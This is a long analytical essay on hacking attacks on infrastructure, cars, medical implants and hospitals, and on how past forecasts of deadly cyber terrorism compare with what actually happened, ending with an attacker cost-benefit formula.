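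The count of zero attacks by terrorist groups depends on excluding pro-Russian hacktivists, who attack in public and for political reasons. A US alert, reproduced in the Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month*, names several such groups that have broken into water, food and energy sites through poorly protected remote connections, sometimes causing physical damage. US prosecutors say that one of them, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water. They say it also spoiled thousands of pounds of meat at a Los Angeles plant, where ammonia leaked.

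Those attacks had a political aim, used an intrusion and caused damage, so whether they count as terrorism depends on who was responsible. The prosecutors allege that Russian military intelligence founded, funded and directed the group, which would make the attacks state sabotage. If the group instead acted for itself, in order to frighten Americans, its attacks would pass all four tests and be the first terrorist cyber-physical attacks on record. They caused losses of water and meat but no deaths.

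## Attacks on cars and medical devices

Most attacks on water and power systems never came close to killing anyone, because tanks, spare pumps and staff who could run equipment by hand protected the public when a controller was hacked. A car's brakes and a heart implant have much less backup. Researchers have taken control of cars and implants many times since 2008, but as of December 2026 there is no well-documented case of an attacker injuring or killing someone by hacking a car or a medical device.

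### What researchers did to cars

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that run the engine, brakes, locks and lights and exchange messages over shared wiring. In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), computer scientists from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego described connecting their own equipment to that wiring in an ordinary production car. They could falsify the speedometer, stop the engine, and apply or release the brakes whatever the driver did. They said that this took "significant sophistication" and that they knew of no attackers targeting cars.

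Critics pointed out that the researchers had needed physical access to the car, and that anyone with such access could cut the brake lines. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues at the two universities responded a year later with *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. Mechanics' diagnostic equipment, the CD player, Bluetooth and the car's mobile phone connection each gave them control of the car. In one test they took over two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and sent both a single command, which for safety only made the audio systems chime.

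Checkoway and colleagues could imagine terrorists infecting large numbers of cars and releasing all the brakes at high speed, but they called such threats "highly speculative" and studied theft and eavesdropping instead. They carried out both on their own car. In the theft, their software unlocked the doors and started the engine so that an accomplice with no technical skill could drive the car, though only forwards and backwards because nobody wanted to break the steering lock. Fifteen years later, theft is common, but there has been no mass brake failure of the kind they imagined.

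The best-known demonstration came in July 2015. Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security company IOActive, took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, drove it on a highway. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes Greenberg's account, in which the two disabled the transmission in traffic. Greenberg rolled down an exit ramp and restarted the car to get it moving again. Miller and Valasek later cut the brakes in an empty lot, and the Jeep slid into a ditch. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

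The FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a 2016 warning issued with the US road safety regulator, lists what the researchers could do at different speeds. At five to ten miles an hour they could shut down the engine, disable the brakes and affect the steering. At any speed they could operate the locks, turn signals, rev counter, radio, heating and navigation. Losing the transmission while surrounded by trucks could still have killed Greenberg, but the researchers could not have steered the Jeep into them. In 2016 they demonstrated much more control over the steering, but according to Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016), they had to be in the car to do it.

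Accounts of how long the work took range from "several months" (the FBI's warning) to "the past year" (Fortune, 2015) to three years (the researchers), mostly because they use different starting points. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) explain that they began in 2012 with a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and worked on a Ford and a Toyota to which they had physical access. In 2014 they compared the designs of many models to see which would be easiest to attack remotely. The Jeep was among the three most promising, and they could afford one. So they spent months on the Jeep after years of practice on other cars, and they had picked a weak target.

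Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, issued a software fix on 16 July, five days before Wired published its story. On 24 July it recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States, and the mobile network that connected them blocked the long-distance route of attack. The company said it knew of no injuries or accidents from such hacking apart from the demonstration, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*.

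The regulator gave three reasons for treating the flaw as an unreasonable safety risk: attackers could reach critical controls, a huge number of vehicles might be vulnerable, and the researchers were about to publish most of their method. The research that exposed the danger had therefore also made an attack more likely. Mark Rosekind, who headed the regulator, said in Carrier Management (2015) that the recall set an important precedent for handling such flaws.

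### Driverless cars as weapons

In 2014 the Guardian obtained an internal FBI report predicting that self-driving technology would make a car "more of a potential lethal weapon". According to The Irish Times' *FBI warns driverless cars could be ‘lethal weapons’*, the analysts' concerns included criminals who would have both hands free during a chase and could shoot at the police. The image that people remember, a driverless car packed with explosives, was the newspaper's guess at what the phrase meant. The analysts expected self-driving cars to be approved for public use within five to seven years. Driverless taxis have carried paying passengers in Phoenix since 2020, so the analysts were about right on the technology.

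Others did warn specifically about terrorists. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Black (2018) repeated a claim by the Finnish security company F-Secure that it had "concrete evidence" that Islamic State was interested in self-driving cars. The group was reportedly considering them for ramming attacks and to replace suicide bombers. That interest is believable, since terrorists had recently killed many people by driving ordinary vehicles into crowds.

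But neither scenario requires hacking. A terrorist who buys a self-driving car and sends it somewhere with a bomb has not broken into a computer, so the attack would fail the test of means. It would count as a cyber-physical attack only if the terrorist had taken over somebody else's car or broken into the software to remove its safety limits. The threat in the FBI's warning therefore has different obstacles from the Jeep hack, though people often cite the two together as if both were about car hacking.

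### What has happened to cars on the road

The first well-known mass attack on cars happened before the universities presented their 2010 experiment. Early that year, customers of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns kept sounding. The dealership had fitted the cars with devices that let it disable the ignition when buyers fell behind on payments and sound the horn to help its agents find a car.

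*Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reported that police arrested a 20-year-old whom the dealership had fired. Police said the suspect had used a former colleague's password to disable more than 100 cars. Owners missed work and had to call tow trucks. The dealership first suspected mechanical faults, as the engineers at Maroochy had, even though someone had also altered its records, entering the dead rapper Tupac Shakur as a buyer. Police traced the intrusions to the suspect's computer.

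The intruder did not need Miller and Valasek's skills, because the dealership had already built a remote off switch and the suspect had a password for it. The system also limited the harm, because it could not stop a moving car, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars*. The case also resembles Maroochy in its motive, which seems to have been a grudge or a prank, with no political demand.

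On 1 September 2022, someone placed false orders with Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, and sent dozens of drivers to the same address on Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main avenue in Moscow. The company said that drivers spent about 40 minutes in the resulting jam. Accounts linked to Anonymous, the loose hacker collective, claimed responsibility as part of their campaign against Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If the claim is true, the attack had a political aim and perhaps a non-state actor behind it. It harmed nobody, and the hackers never controlled a car, since human drivers were following what looked like ordinary orders.

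In January 2026 hackers attacked the computers of Delta, a Russian car alarm company, and some owners could no longer unlock or start their cars with its app (McManus 2026, *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*). As in Austin and Moscow, the attackers targeted a central service that many cars or drivers depended on. Swedish researchers warned in October 2026 that security gaps had moved from cars' own systems to apps and cloud services (Göteborgs universitet, *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker*). More than a third of the software flaws they studied came from outside the car (McRae 2026, *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*). A month later, Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* described flaws, since fixed, that could have let a hacker unlock and start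 every connected car from two large manufacturers.

A weakness in a central service makes it easier to disable many cars than to crash one. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026) argues that an attacker would have to get past several layers of security to reach the steering or brakes, and that mass shutdowns and data theft are more realistic threats. It cites a Norwegian investigation that found the manufacturer of Chinese-built electric buses could still reach some of their systems over a mobile connection. The Norwegians worried much more that someone abroad could stop the buses than that anyone would drive them remotely. Such a shutdown could do a lot of economic damage, and could cost lives if it hit ambulances, but it is not the kind of attack that was predicted.

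Thieves have exploited car electronics the most. The British government estimated in 2025 that criminals used electronic devices in about 40 percent of vehicle thefts in England and Wales. Thieves stole the car of Ian Tabor, a security researcher, after reaching its electronics through the wiring behind a headlight. Car thieves have no reason to crash a car, so their growing skill has not led to attacks on brakes.

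Hackers can still get into the cars themselves. *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars* (Paganini, 2026) describes a remote hack of a Chinese pickup that gave control of its lights and audio and allowed surveillance of the cabin. PCA Cyber Security, a Hungarian company that tests vehicles for manufacturers, has shown that an intruder can sometimes get from a car's entertainment system to its steering. But Tamás Pentz, PCA's head of intelligence, told McManus in December 2026 that most such flaws appeared only in research and that there was no record of such attacks. He thought criminals either lacked the technology or saw too little return. However, McManus cites a 2026 survey in which 83 percent of automotive software developers thought cars were likely to be significant targets within three years.

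People who suspect that a secret attack has happened most often cite the death of the American journalist Michael Hastings, whose car hit a tree in Los Angeles in June 2013. Richard Clarke, the former White House counterterrorism coordinator, said that what was known about the crash was "consistent with a car cyber attack", but it was also consistent with many other causes. Police found no sign of foul play and the coroner ruled the death an accident, so it does not belong in the incident record.

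The closest real case is still the 2008 Polish tram attack, which injured a dozen passengers. Polish police blamed a 14-year-old who had built a device to switch the track points. The signalling system accepted the device's commands, and the trams could not leave the rails to avoid each other. A car's driver can brake or steer away, although the driver in the Jeep test still needed luck.

### Hacking implants and insulin pumps

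Research on medical devices started slightly earlier and involved some of the same people. Tadayoshi Kohno, who helped lead the car experiments, also co-wrote *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin and colleagues, 2008). An implantable defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest, monitors the heartbeat, and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors adjust it by radio so that they don't have to operate again.

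The team worked out how the defibrillator communicated and then imitated the doctor's equipment. They read a patient's name and medical data from the defibrillator, changed its settings so that it would not respond to a dangerous heart rhythm, and made it deliver a shock on command. It was in a laboratory, not in a person. The New York Times reported that the experiment took more than $30,000 of equipment and a sustained effort by specialists, and that the defibrillator was within two inches of the test gear. The researchers stressed that they knew of no attack on a patient and that the benefits of such implants far outweighed the risk.

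Researchers soon demonstrated attacks from farther away. In August 2011 Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, showed at a conference in Las Vegas that an attacker could interfere with the insulin pump he was wearing. Insulin pumps deliver small doses under the skin throughout the day, and a large overdose can kill by driving blood sugar too low. A few months later Barnaby Jack, then at the security company McAfee, took control of pumps from as far as 300 feet away and could make them empty their reservoirs.

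In 2012 Jack, who had moved to IOActive, showed a video of an implantable heart device releasing an 830-volt shock on command from a laptop some distance away. He died in July 2013, days before a planned talk on heart implants, so the public never got a full technical account like the one Valasek and Miller later gave for the Jeep. The 2012 claim rests on the video and on what Jack told audiences and reporters. The 2008 study is stronger evidence, but for an attack at much shorter range.

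Patients were the first people known to make regular use of a flaw in insulin pumps. Some older Medtronic pumps accepted commands from equipment that Medtronic hadn't made. People with diabetes used this to connect the pump to a glucose sensor and a small computer that adjusted the dose automatically, years before most patients could buy a system that did so. In June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that a stranger could use the same flaw to give a patient too much insulin or none. Medtronic recalled the pumps, which about 4,000 Americans were still using. Some people with diabetes kept looking for second-hand ones because the flaw let them automate their doses.

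### Cheney's defibrillator and the pacemaker recall

Dick Cheney's doctors acted before any of these demonstrations. Cheney, then vice president, had a history of heart attacks and received a new defibrillator in 2007. His cardiologist, Jonathan Reiner, had its wireless function disabled in case an assassin tried to use it. The two men revealed this on 60 Minutes in October 2013. By then the television series Homeland had depicted a murder of this kind, and a security company had predicted an online murder by the end of 2014.

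Disabling wireless access to Cheney's heart implant was a sensible precaution, but it did not show that ordinary patients were in danger. A vice president might attract a foreign intelligence service with the money to develop an attack on one particular implant. Cheney also lost little by giving up wireless access, because he had doctors close by at all times. Most patients benefit from it because a clinic can notice a failing battery or an irregular heartbeat between visits.

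The largest recall of heart implants over a hacking risk began with a short seller's report. In August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters, which had bet that St. Jude Medical's shares would fall, said that the company's pacemakers and defibrillators were dangerously insecure. The security company that found the flaws also stood to earn more if the shares fell. St. Jude denied the claims and sued. The financial motives were a good reason for suspicion, but the FDA confirmed in January 2017 that the devices had real vulnerabilities. Abbott had bought St. Jude by then.

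In August 2017 the FDA approved new firmware (built-in software) for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. The FDA classed this as a recall, but patients did not need their pacemakers removed. Clinic staff installed the update in about three minutes while the pacemaker kept pacing the heart in a basic backup mode.

The update itself carried some risk. Based on the manufacturer's earlier updates, the FDA expected about 0.003 percent of devices to stop working completely, or about 14 pacemakers if all 465,000 patients accepted the update. These failures would happen in a clinic with staff at hand, but the patients might depend on their pacemakers. Meanwhile, nobody had reported an attack on the pacemakers. The FDA and Abbott advised against replacing the devices as a precaution, and left patients to discuss the update with their doctors. Given those numbers, declining the update was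 not reckless, though the chance of an attack might have grown as details of the flaw spread.

The FDA said in 2017 that it knew of no reports of patient harm from the pacemaker flaws, and in 2019 that it had no confirmed reports of harm from the insulin pumps. In January 2025, it warned that some patient monitors made by Contec, a Chinese company, contained a backdoor. These monitors display a patient's heartbeat and other vital signs, so false readings could lead to the wrong treatment. The agency said it knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths connected with the flaw.

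Each of these statements covers only one product and only reported harm. Doctors do not routinely examine an implant's software after a patient dies, so a single skilful murder might go unnoticed. A campaign meant to frighten the public would be much harder to miss, because the attacker would want people to know about it.

### Deaths in hospitals hit by ransomware

Criminals have indirectly harmed patients by locking hospitals' computers. These cases are the best evidence that hacking can contribute to deaths.

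In a 2023 working paper, *Hacked to Pieces?*, Hannah McGlave, Claire Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay of the University of Minnesota tried to measure the effect. They combined a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals with hospitals' claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They compared changes at the attacked hospitals with changes over the same period at hospitals that had not been attacked. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by roughly a fifth.

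That fall makes deaths hard to compare. Ambulances take some of the sickest patients elsewhere, so the patients admitted during an attack differ from those admitted before it. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. About 3 in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients normally die in hospital, but during an attack the figure rose to about 4 in 100. From this they estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

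The estimate leaves out patients with other insurance and anyone who died because an ambulance had to drive further, so the full number could be higher. It also assumes that, without the attacks, death rates at the attacked hospitals would have changed as they did at the other hospitals. Because it is a statistical total, it cannot identify which patients died because of the attacks.

Researchers at Imperial College London found that English hospitals infected by WannaCry in May 2017 had fewer admissions but no increase in deaths. The main disruption lasted only about a week, so a small rise in deaths would have been easy to miss. Researchers also studied two San Diego hospitals near a hospital group hit by ransomware in 2021. Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent before the attack to 4.5 percent during it.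 There were only a few dozen patients, but the result suggests that an attack can also harm patients at hospitals whose computers are working.

Linking a particular death to an attack has proved difficult. In September 2020 ransomware crippled the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany. An ambulance crew had to take a 78-year-old woman with a ruptured artery to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away. She died after the diversion delayed her treatment by around an hour. Newspapers around the world reported her death as the first caused by ransomware. Prosecutors in Cologne investigated possible negligent homicide, but after about two months they concluded that they could not establish that the delay had caused her death. She was so ill that she would probably have died anyway. The attackers seem to have meant to hit the university, not its hospital, and they handed over the decryption key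 when police told them of the mistake.

A mother sued Springhill Medical Center in Alabama over the death of her daughter, who was born there with severe brain damage during a ransomware attack in July 2019 and died nine months later. The attack had cut off the screens at the nurses' station that showed the babies' heart rates. The mother argued that staff would otherwise have noticed the baby's distress in time for a caesarean. The hospital denied responsibility.

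On 3 June 2024 a criminal group called Qilin attacked the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. Without them, Synnovis could process only a small part of its normal workload. Hospitals could not match blood to patients as quickly as usual, so they relied on type O, which is safe for most people, and the health service appealed for donors. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures.

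A year later King's College Hospital, one of the two trusts, confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its safety investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack on Synnovis.

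## Scoring the forecasts against the record

Many of the warnings can't be checked against the incident record because the forecasters never specified what would prove them wrong. A forecast can be scored if it specifies an event, a threshold of harm and a deadline. If it also includes a probability, one can measure how far off it was.

Leon Panetta warned in 2012 that attackers could shut down the power grid across large parts of the country, but like most such forecasts, his lacked details needed to score it. A scoreable version might read: "By the end of 2022, a state or an extremist group will use a computer intrusion to cut off power to at least ten million Americans for a day, with a probability of 10 percent." The attackers, the means and the power cut come from his speech, while the deadline, the number of people, the duration and the probability are made up for this example.

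### Panetta's warning and Lloyd's scenario

Panetta (2012), in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, used the word "could" for each of the disasters he described, from derailed trains to poisoned water. A quiet decade does not refute the claim that such disasters are possible. The blackout in Ukraine three years later showed that hackers can cut power, though only for a few hours in that case. Panetta also made claims about the present, including that intruders had already got into the control systems of American infrastructure. He was also trying to persuade Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill, which the Senate blocked a month later.

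A scenario differs from a forecast because its writers deliberately choose an extreme event and work out the consequences. The best-known example is *Business Blackout* (2015), by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge. In it, an unidentified group hires hackers who damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. The blackout leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, without power, some for weeks, and costs the American economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version.

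The report states that the event "is not likely to occur" and that the scenario is not a prediction, which people overlook when they cite those numbers as one. Lloyd's did give a rough probability in the report, judging the scenario to be within the 1-in-200-year range that insurers must be able to survive.

If the chance of such a blackout is exactly 1 in 200 each year, the chance of having none in the 11 years from 2015 to 2026 is 0.995^11, or about 95 percent. The lack of one so far is therefore almost no evidence against Lloyd's estimate. It would take nearly 140 years for one to become more likely than not.

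### Murder by internet

Internet Identity (IID), a cybersecurity company in Tacoma, Washington, made the first well-known forecast with a date. Its 2012 press release, *Ubiquitous Internet Connections Will Allow Death By Device*, predicted that by 2014 criminals would be murdering people through internet-connected devices such as pacemakers, cars and hospital drips. IID also expected at least one intrusion into something like a power grid to cause billions of dollars in damage.

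"By 2014" could mean before the year began or before it ended. IID cleared this up a year later by predicting that the first "public case of murder" through a hacked device would come in 2014, according to IT Pro's *First IoT-mediated murder could occur in 2014, experts warn*. The word "public" also makes the forecast possible to score, since nobody could check a forecast of secret murders.

The forecast became famous when Europol, the European Union's police agency, cited it, and people sometimes attribute it to Europol. But Europol (2014) wrote only that more attacks on connected devices could be expected, including "physical injury and possible death". It gave no date and cited IID in a footnote.

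In October 2014 Rod Rasmussen, IID's president, told The Independent that the first reported murder had yet to happen, but that if it did not come in 2014 it would probably come within the next few years. He also said that "death by internet" was already a reality because online blackmail had driven people to suicide. Blackmail is a much older crime, unrelated to hacking pacemakers. Twelve years later there is still no well-documented murder of the kind IID described, so both the original forecast and the extended one were wrong. The prediction about the grid also failed, because the Ukrainian blackout came a year too late and did far less damage than predicted.

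### Gartner's forecasts of deaths

The technology advisory company Gartner (2020) predicted that the financial impact of cyber-physical attacks with fatal casualties would exceed $50 billion by 2023. The following July, Gartner (2021) repeated the figure and added that by 2025 attackers would have used operational technology "to successfully harm or kill humans". Neither press release gives a probability.

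The $50 billion forecast was badly wrong. There are no recorded deaths from tampering with physical equipment in those years. Gartner's definition of a cyber-physical system is broad enough to include hospitals, so the deaths that researchers have linked to hospital ransomware might count on a generous reading, but the losses would still fall far short of $50 billion. NotPetya, Russian malware that was probably the costliest cyber attack ever, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, with no known deaths.

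Gartner's forecast for 2025 would have come true if an attack had injured one person. The Polish tram attack had already injured a dozen passengers in 2008, so Gartner was predicting a repeat of a rare event. The two closest candidates after the forecast were the attack on Lviv's heating and the ammonia leak at the Los Angeles meat plant, both in 2024. Neither caused any reported injuries. Gartner was right if two days in a freezing flat count as harm, but the phrase "harm or kill" suggests bodily injury, so the forecast was wrong, though not by much.

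In December, Gartner (2021) made a third prediction, that by 2025 a security breach would halt a critical physical system at 30 percent of critical infrastructure organisations. Scoring this would require a list of the organisations and a count of the breaches, and Gartner did not specify which organisations it meant. If they include American water systems, 30 percent of those is about 45,000. Even in July 2026, the worst month on record, CISA observed malicious activity against a little over 100. Gartner may have meant only large organisations, but there is no sign that the share ever came close to 30 percent among them either.

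### Two surveys with no threshold of harm

The World Economic Forum surveyed and interviewed more than 300 security experts and business leaders for a report it wrote with the consulting company Accenture. According to the Forum's *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of ‘Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years’* (2023), 93 percent of the experts and 86 percent of the business leaders thought a "far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event" was likely within two years.

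The answers were weaker than that. Infosecurity Magazine's *#WEF23* (2023) explained that the two figures combine people who thought the event "moderately" likely with those who thought it "very" likely. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported that 91 percent of all respondents considered it "at least somewhat likely". A person who believes there is a one-in-four chance of a catastrophe could reasonably call it somewhat likely, so nearly all respondents could agree with the statement even if most of them thought the catastrophe would probably not happen.

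The press release did not define "catastrophic". The forecast's two years ended in January 2025 without a cyber event that killed large numbers of people or crippled a country. But in February 2024 criminals locked the computers of Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical bills, and disrupted payments to doctors and hospitals for weeks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. The crash was an accident, but it might still count because the survey statement quoted in the press release refers to a "cyber event". The release also calls the predicted event an attack, which would exclude accidents. The forecast could therefore be judged right because of either incident, or wrong.

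Black Hat's *Portrait of an Imminent Cyberthreat* (2017) surveyed 580 attendees of the security conference. Sixty percent agreed that a successful cyber attack on American critical infrastructure would occur within two years, but only 20 percent of all respondents agreed strongly. Another 30 percent were neutral and 10 percent disagreed.

Black Hat listed healthcare among the critical infrastructure industries, and ransomware had already hit American hospitals in 2016. NotPetya disrupted a hospital group in Pennsylvania on 27 June 2017, the same month as the survey. So the 60 percent were right, some perhaps within days, but only because almost any serious intrusion at a hospital, bank or city government would have counted. The others presumably imagined something much bigger. In Black Hat's *Cyber Threats in Turbulent Times* (2020), respondents widely thought critical infrastructure was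 at record-high risk. That view can't be scored, because the risk could be at a record high even in a year with few attacks.

### Pew's question and NotPetya

For *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014), the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked whether, by 2025, a major cyber attack would have caused "widespread harm" to a nation's security and its ability to defend itself. Pew defined widespread harm as significant loss of life, or property losses, damage or theft "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". Of the 1,642 people who answered, 61 percent said yes and 39 percent said no.

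Pew Research Center (2014) invited more than 12,000 experts and interested members of the public, partly through mailing lists, and counted the 1,642 who chose to reply. They were not all specialists in cyber attacks, and a third described their main area of interest in the internet as "other". Pew warned that the results do not represent any wider group.

NotPetya is the strongest candidate for an attack that fulfilled the forecasts. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It shut down computers at Ukrainian ministries, banks and power companies, and spread to multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. In 2018 Wired reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The magazine also listed losses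 at six large companies totaling about $2.3 billion, so most of the estimate covers victims that did not publish their losses or were too small to list.

Pew's threshold has several parts, and NotPetya does not clearly meet any of them:

- Nobody has reported a significant loss of life.
- "Tens of billions" normally means at least twenty, and the estimate is about half that. The phrase "at the levels of" leaves some room for argument.
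- The harm had to fall on a nation's security and its capacity to defend itself. Ukraine suffered serious disruption, but it kept functioning, and a large part of the money was lost by companies in other countries.

The best answer is therefore no, though a reasonable judge could disagree. No later attack through 2025 came closer. The threshold also included theft, but the largest known single theft by hackers was about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, taken from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

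A yes to Pew's question would not have confirmed the fear of deadly sabotage, because financial losses alone could meet its threshold. NotPetya destroyed data but did not manipulate pumps, breakers or brakes, and a state was responsible for it.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Treated as a probability, Pew's 61 percent scores 0.61² = 0.37 if the answer is no, which is worse than a forecast of 50 percent, and (0.61 − 1)² = 0.15 if the answer is yes.

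But the share of people who say yes is not a probability. Suppose everyone who said yes thought the chance was 51 percent, and everyone who said no thought it was 5 percent. The average forecast is then 33 percent, which scores 0.11 if the event did not happen. If the yes group instead thought the chance was 95 percent and the no group thought it was 30 percent, the average is 70 percent and the score is 0.49. The share who said yes is the same in both cases. Pew did not ask for probabilities, so nobody can calculate the actual score.

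The written answers add to the doubt about what the 61 percent meant. Some who said yes pointed to Stuxnet as a major attack that had already happened, although its damage was far below tens of billions of dollars. Dave Kissoondoyal, a chief executive who also said yes, wrote that he would not say a major attack would have caused widespread harm, but that "the risks will be there".

One of the best predictions came in a comment by Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist at SRI International, an American research institute. He expected damage to manufacturers or utilities to reach billions of dollars, but so slowly that people would accept it as another cost of doing business. Ransomware has done roughly this to manufacturers.

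### Forecasts that named terrorists

Collecting the dated forecasts in one place shows which attackers they had in mind.

| Forecast | Attacker named | Threshold of harm | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID, murder by device | Criminals | One public murder | End of 2014 | Wrong |
| IID, attack on a grid or similar | None | Billions of dollars | End of 2014 | Wrong |
| Pew Research Center | None | Significant loss of life, or tens of billions of dollars | 2025 | Probably no, but NotPetya came close |
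| Black Hat | None | None | June 2019 | Right, because almost anything would count |
| Gartner, fatal attacks | None | $50 billion | 2023 | Wrong |
| Gartner, harm or kill | None | One injury | 2025 | Wrong, but not by much |
| Gartner, halted systems | None | 30 percent of organisations | 2025 | Probably wrong, but nobody can count it |
| World Economic Forum | None | "Catastrophic" | January 2025 | Cannot be scored |

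None of the eight forecasts mentions terrorists. Officials such as Tom Ridge and Panetta did, but they set no deadline. The closest to a dated forecast about terrorists is another part of Kissoondoyal's comment, which predicted "widespread use of cyber terrorism" by 2025. That did not happen under any definition that requires physical harm and a non-state attacker.

A forecast of cyber attacks by anyone is much more likely to come true than a forecast of cyber attacks by terrorists, and states account for the near misses. Russia was responsible for NotPetya and is suspected of the attacks in Lviv and at the meat plant. These cases give some support to warnings about cyber attacks in general but very little to warnings about terrorists.

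Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, did separate the attackers in an earlier audit. In 2011 he reviewed a report that Dartmouth College's Institute for Security Technology Studies had published eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Michael Vatis, who had founded the FBI's centre for protecting infrastructure, oversaw the report. It predicted a "strong possibility" of cyber attacks once the United States retaliated, and discussed four kinds of attacker.

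- Terrorists: the report saw a trend towards the possibility of attacks on critical infrastructure. Healey found no notable case in the following ten years. Terrorists had used computers to raise money, spread propaganda and communicate.
- Hostile states: the report thought that countries such as Iraq or Libya might respond to an American attack with cyber attacks. Healey found nothing noteworthy.
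- Sympathisers and anti-American hackers: the report judged them more likely to attack than either terrorists or states. Healey thought this was correct, but called their attacks "entirely forgettable".
- Thrill seekers: they caused plenty of trouble, but little of it had anything to do with the war on terrorism.

Healey concluded that the predictions were well reasoned, although the worst had not happened. That seems a little generous, because a "possibility" of attack is no easier to refute than Panetta's "could". The prediction about sympathisers deserves more credit, because a claim that one group is more likely to attack than another can turn out false. Healey's list of the decade's notable disruptions to infrastructure included only Estonia and Georgia, and left out Stuxnet, which had been discovered the year before.

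He also quoted a sceptical 2002 assessment by Matt Devost and Neal Pollard of the Terrorism Research Center. They thought al-Qaeda was unlikely to be capable of a sustained attack on critical infrastructure, because the necessary expertise would take years to acquire. Their assessment held up better than most of the alarming forecasts of the time, and it is still right about al-Qaeda more than twenty years later.

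### What forecasters stood to gain

Robert Graham, a security researcher who had broken into power companies' systems to test them, thought the forecasters deserved more scrutiny than the terrorists. In *Why no cyber 9/11 for 15 years?* (Errata Security, 2018), he replied to an article in The Atlantic about why the predicted attacks had not come. He objected to its assumption that the experts were right and reality was at fault.

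Graham's main explanation was that anyone can warn of a digital 9/11 and sound responsible without ever having to produce evidence, while a sceptic gets less press and has to defend an unusual position. He also argued that experts have an incentive to frighten people because they work for organisations with goals of their own. Graham's scepticism is more credible because he also earned his living from security, where fear of hackers is good for business.

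Some of the respondents who answered no to Pew said the hype came from those who would gain most from an atmosphere of fear. Several of the dated forecasts came from such sources. IID sold security services. Gartner used its press releases to advertise its client reports and security conferences. Accenture, which co-wrote the Davos report, sells cybersecurity consulting, and the report's press release quoted the heads of two security companies, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks.

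Bold forecasts also attract attention. Paul Ferguson, a vice president at IID, said in Route Fifty's *Coming in 2014* (2012) that "anybody can do 2013 predictions", so the company had "decided to be bold" and make some for 2014. A blogger at CIO, a magazine for technology managers, then challenged IID to a $10,000 bet on the predicted murder, according to Curseyoukhan's post on the technology site Slashdot, *Security Firm Predicts "Murder By Internet-Connected Devices"*. Such a bet would have given IID a reason to say how likely it really thought the murder was.

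Commercial interest doesn't explain everything, though. Lloyd's also had something to sell, and the foreword to its report says that cyber risk is under-insured, but it was the most careful forecaster about saying how unlikely its disaster was. Insurers lose money if they misjudge a probability, whereas Gartner had less to lose from a forecast that turned out wrong three years later.

The best argument for the warnings is that they were meant to make people protect themselves. Panetta told his audience that the warning signs had been there before September 2001 and that the country had not been ready. An official in his position gets far more blame for staying silent than for raising a false alarm. The defences people built in response may also have stopped some attacks, in which case the warnings were better than they look in hindsight.

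A warning can be worthwhile even when the event is very unlikely. If the blackout in Lloyd's scenario would cost $243 billion and has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is about $1.2 billion a year. It would make sense to spend up to that much each year on a defence that reliably prevented the blackout, even though the blackout would probably not happen in a given person's lifetime.

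That argument justifies warning people about unlikely disasters, but not predicting that one will happen by a certain year. Gartner's 2021 forecast came with ten security measures, such as keeping backups and separating control systems from other networks. Those would have been sensible even if Gartner had put the chance of a death by 2025 at 5 percent.

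## What an attack costs and what it returns

Most forecasters asked whether an attack was possible. Whether anyone carries it out also depends on what else the attacker could do with the same people, money and time. One can write the choice as a sum:

net return = p × V − C − q × L

An attack's expected net return is pV − C − qL, where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what success is worth to the attacker, C is the cost of preparing the attack, q is the chance of capture or retaliation, and L is the attacker's resulting loss. An attack makes sense only if this return is above zero and higher than that of the attacker's other options.

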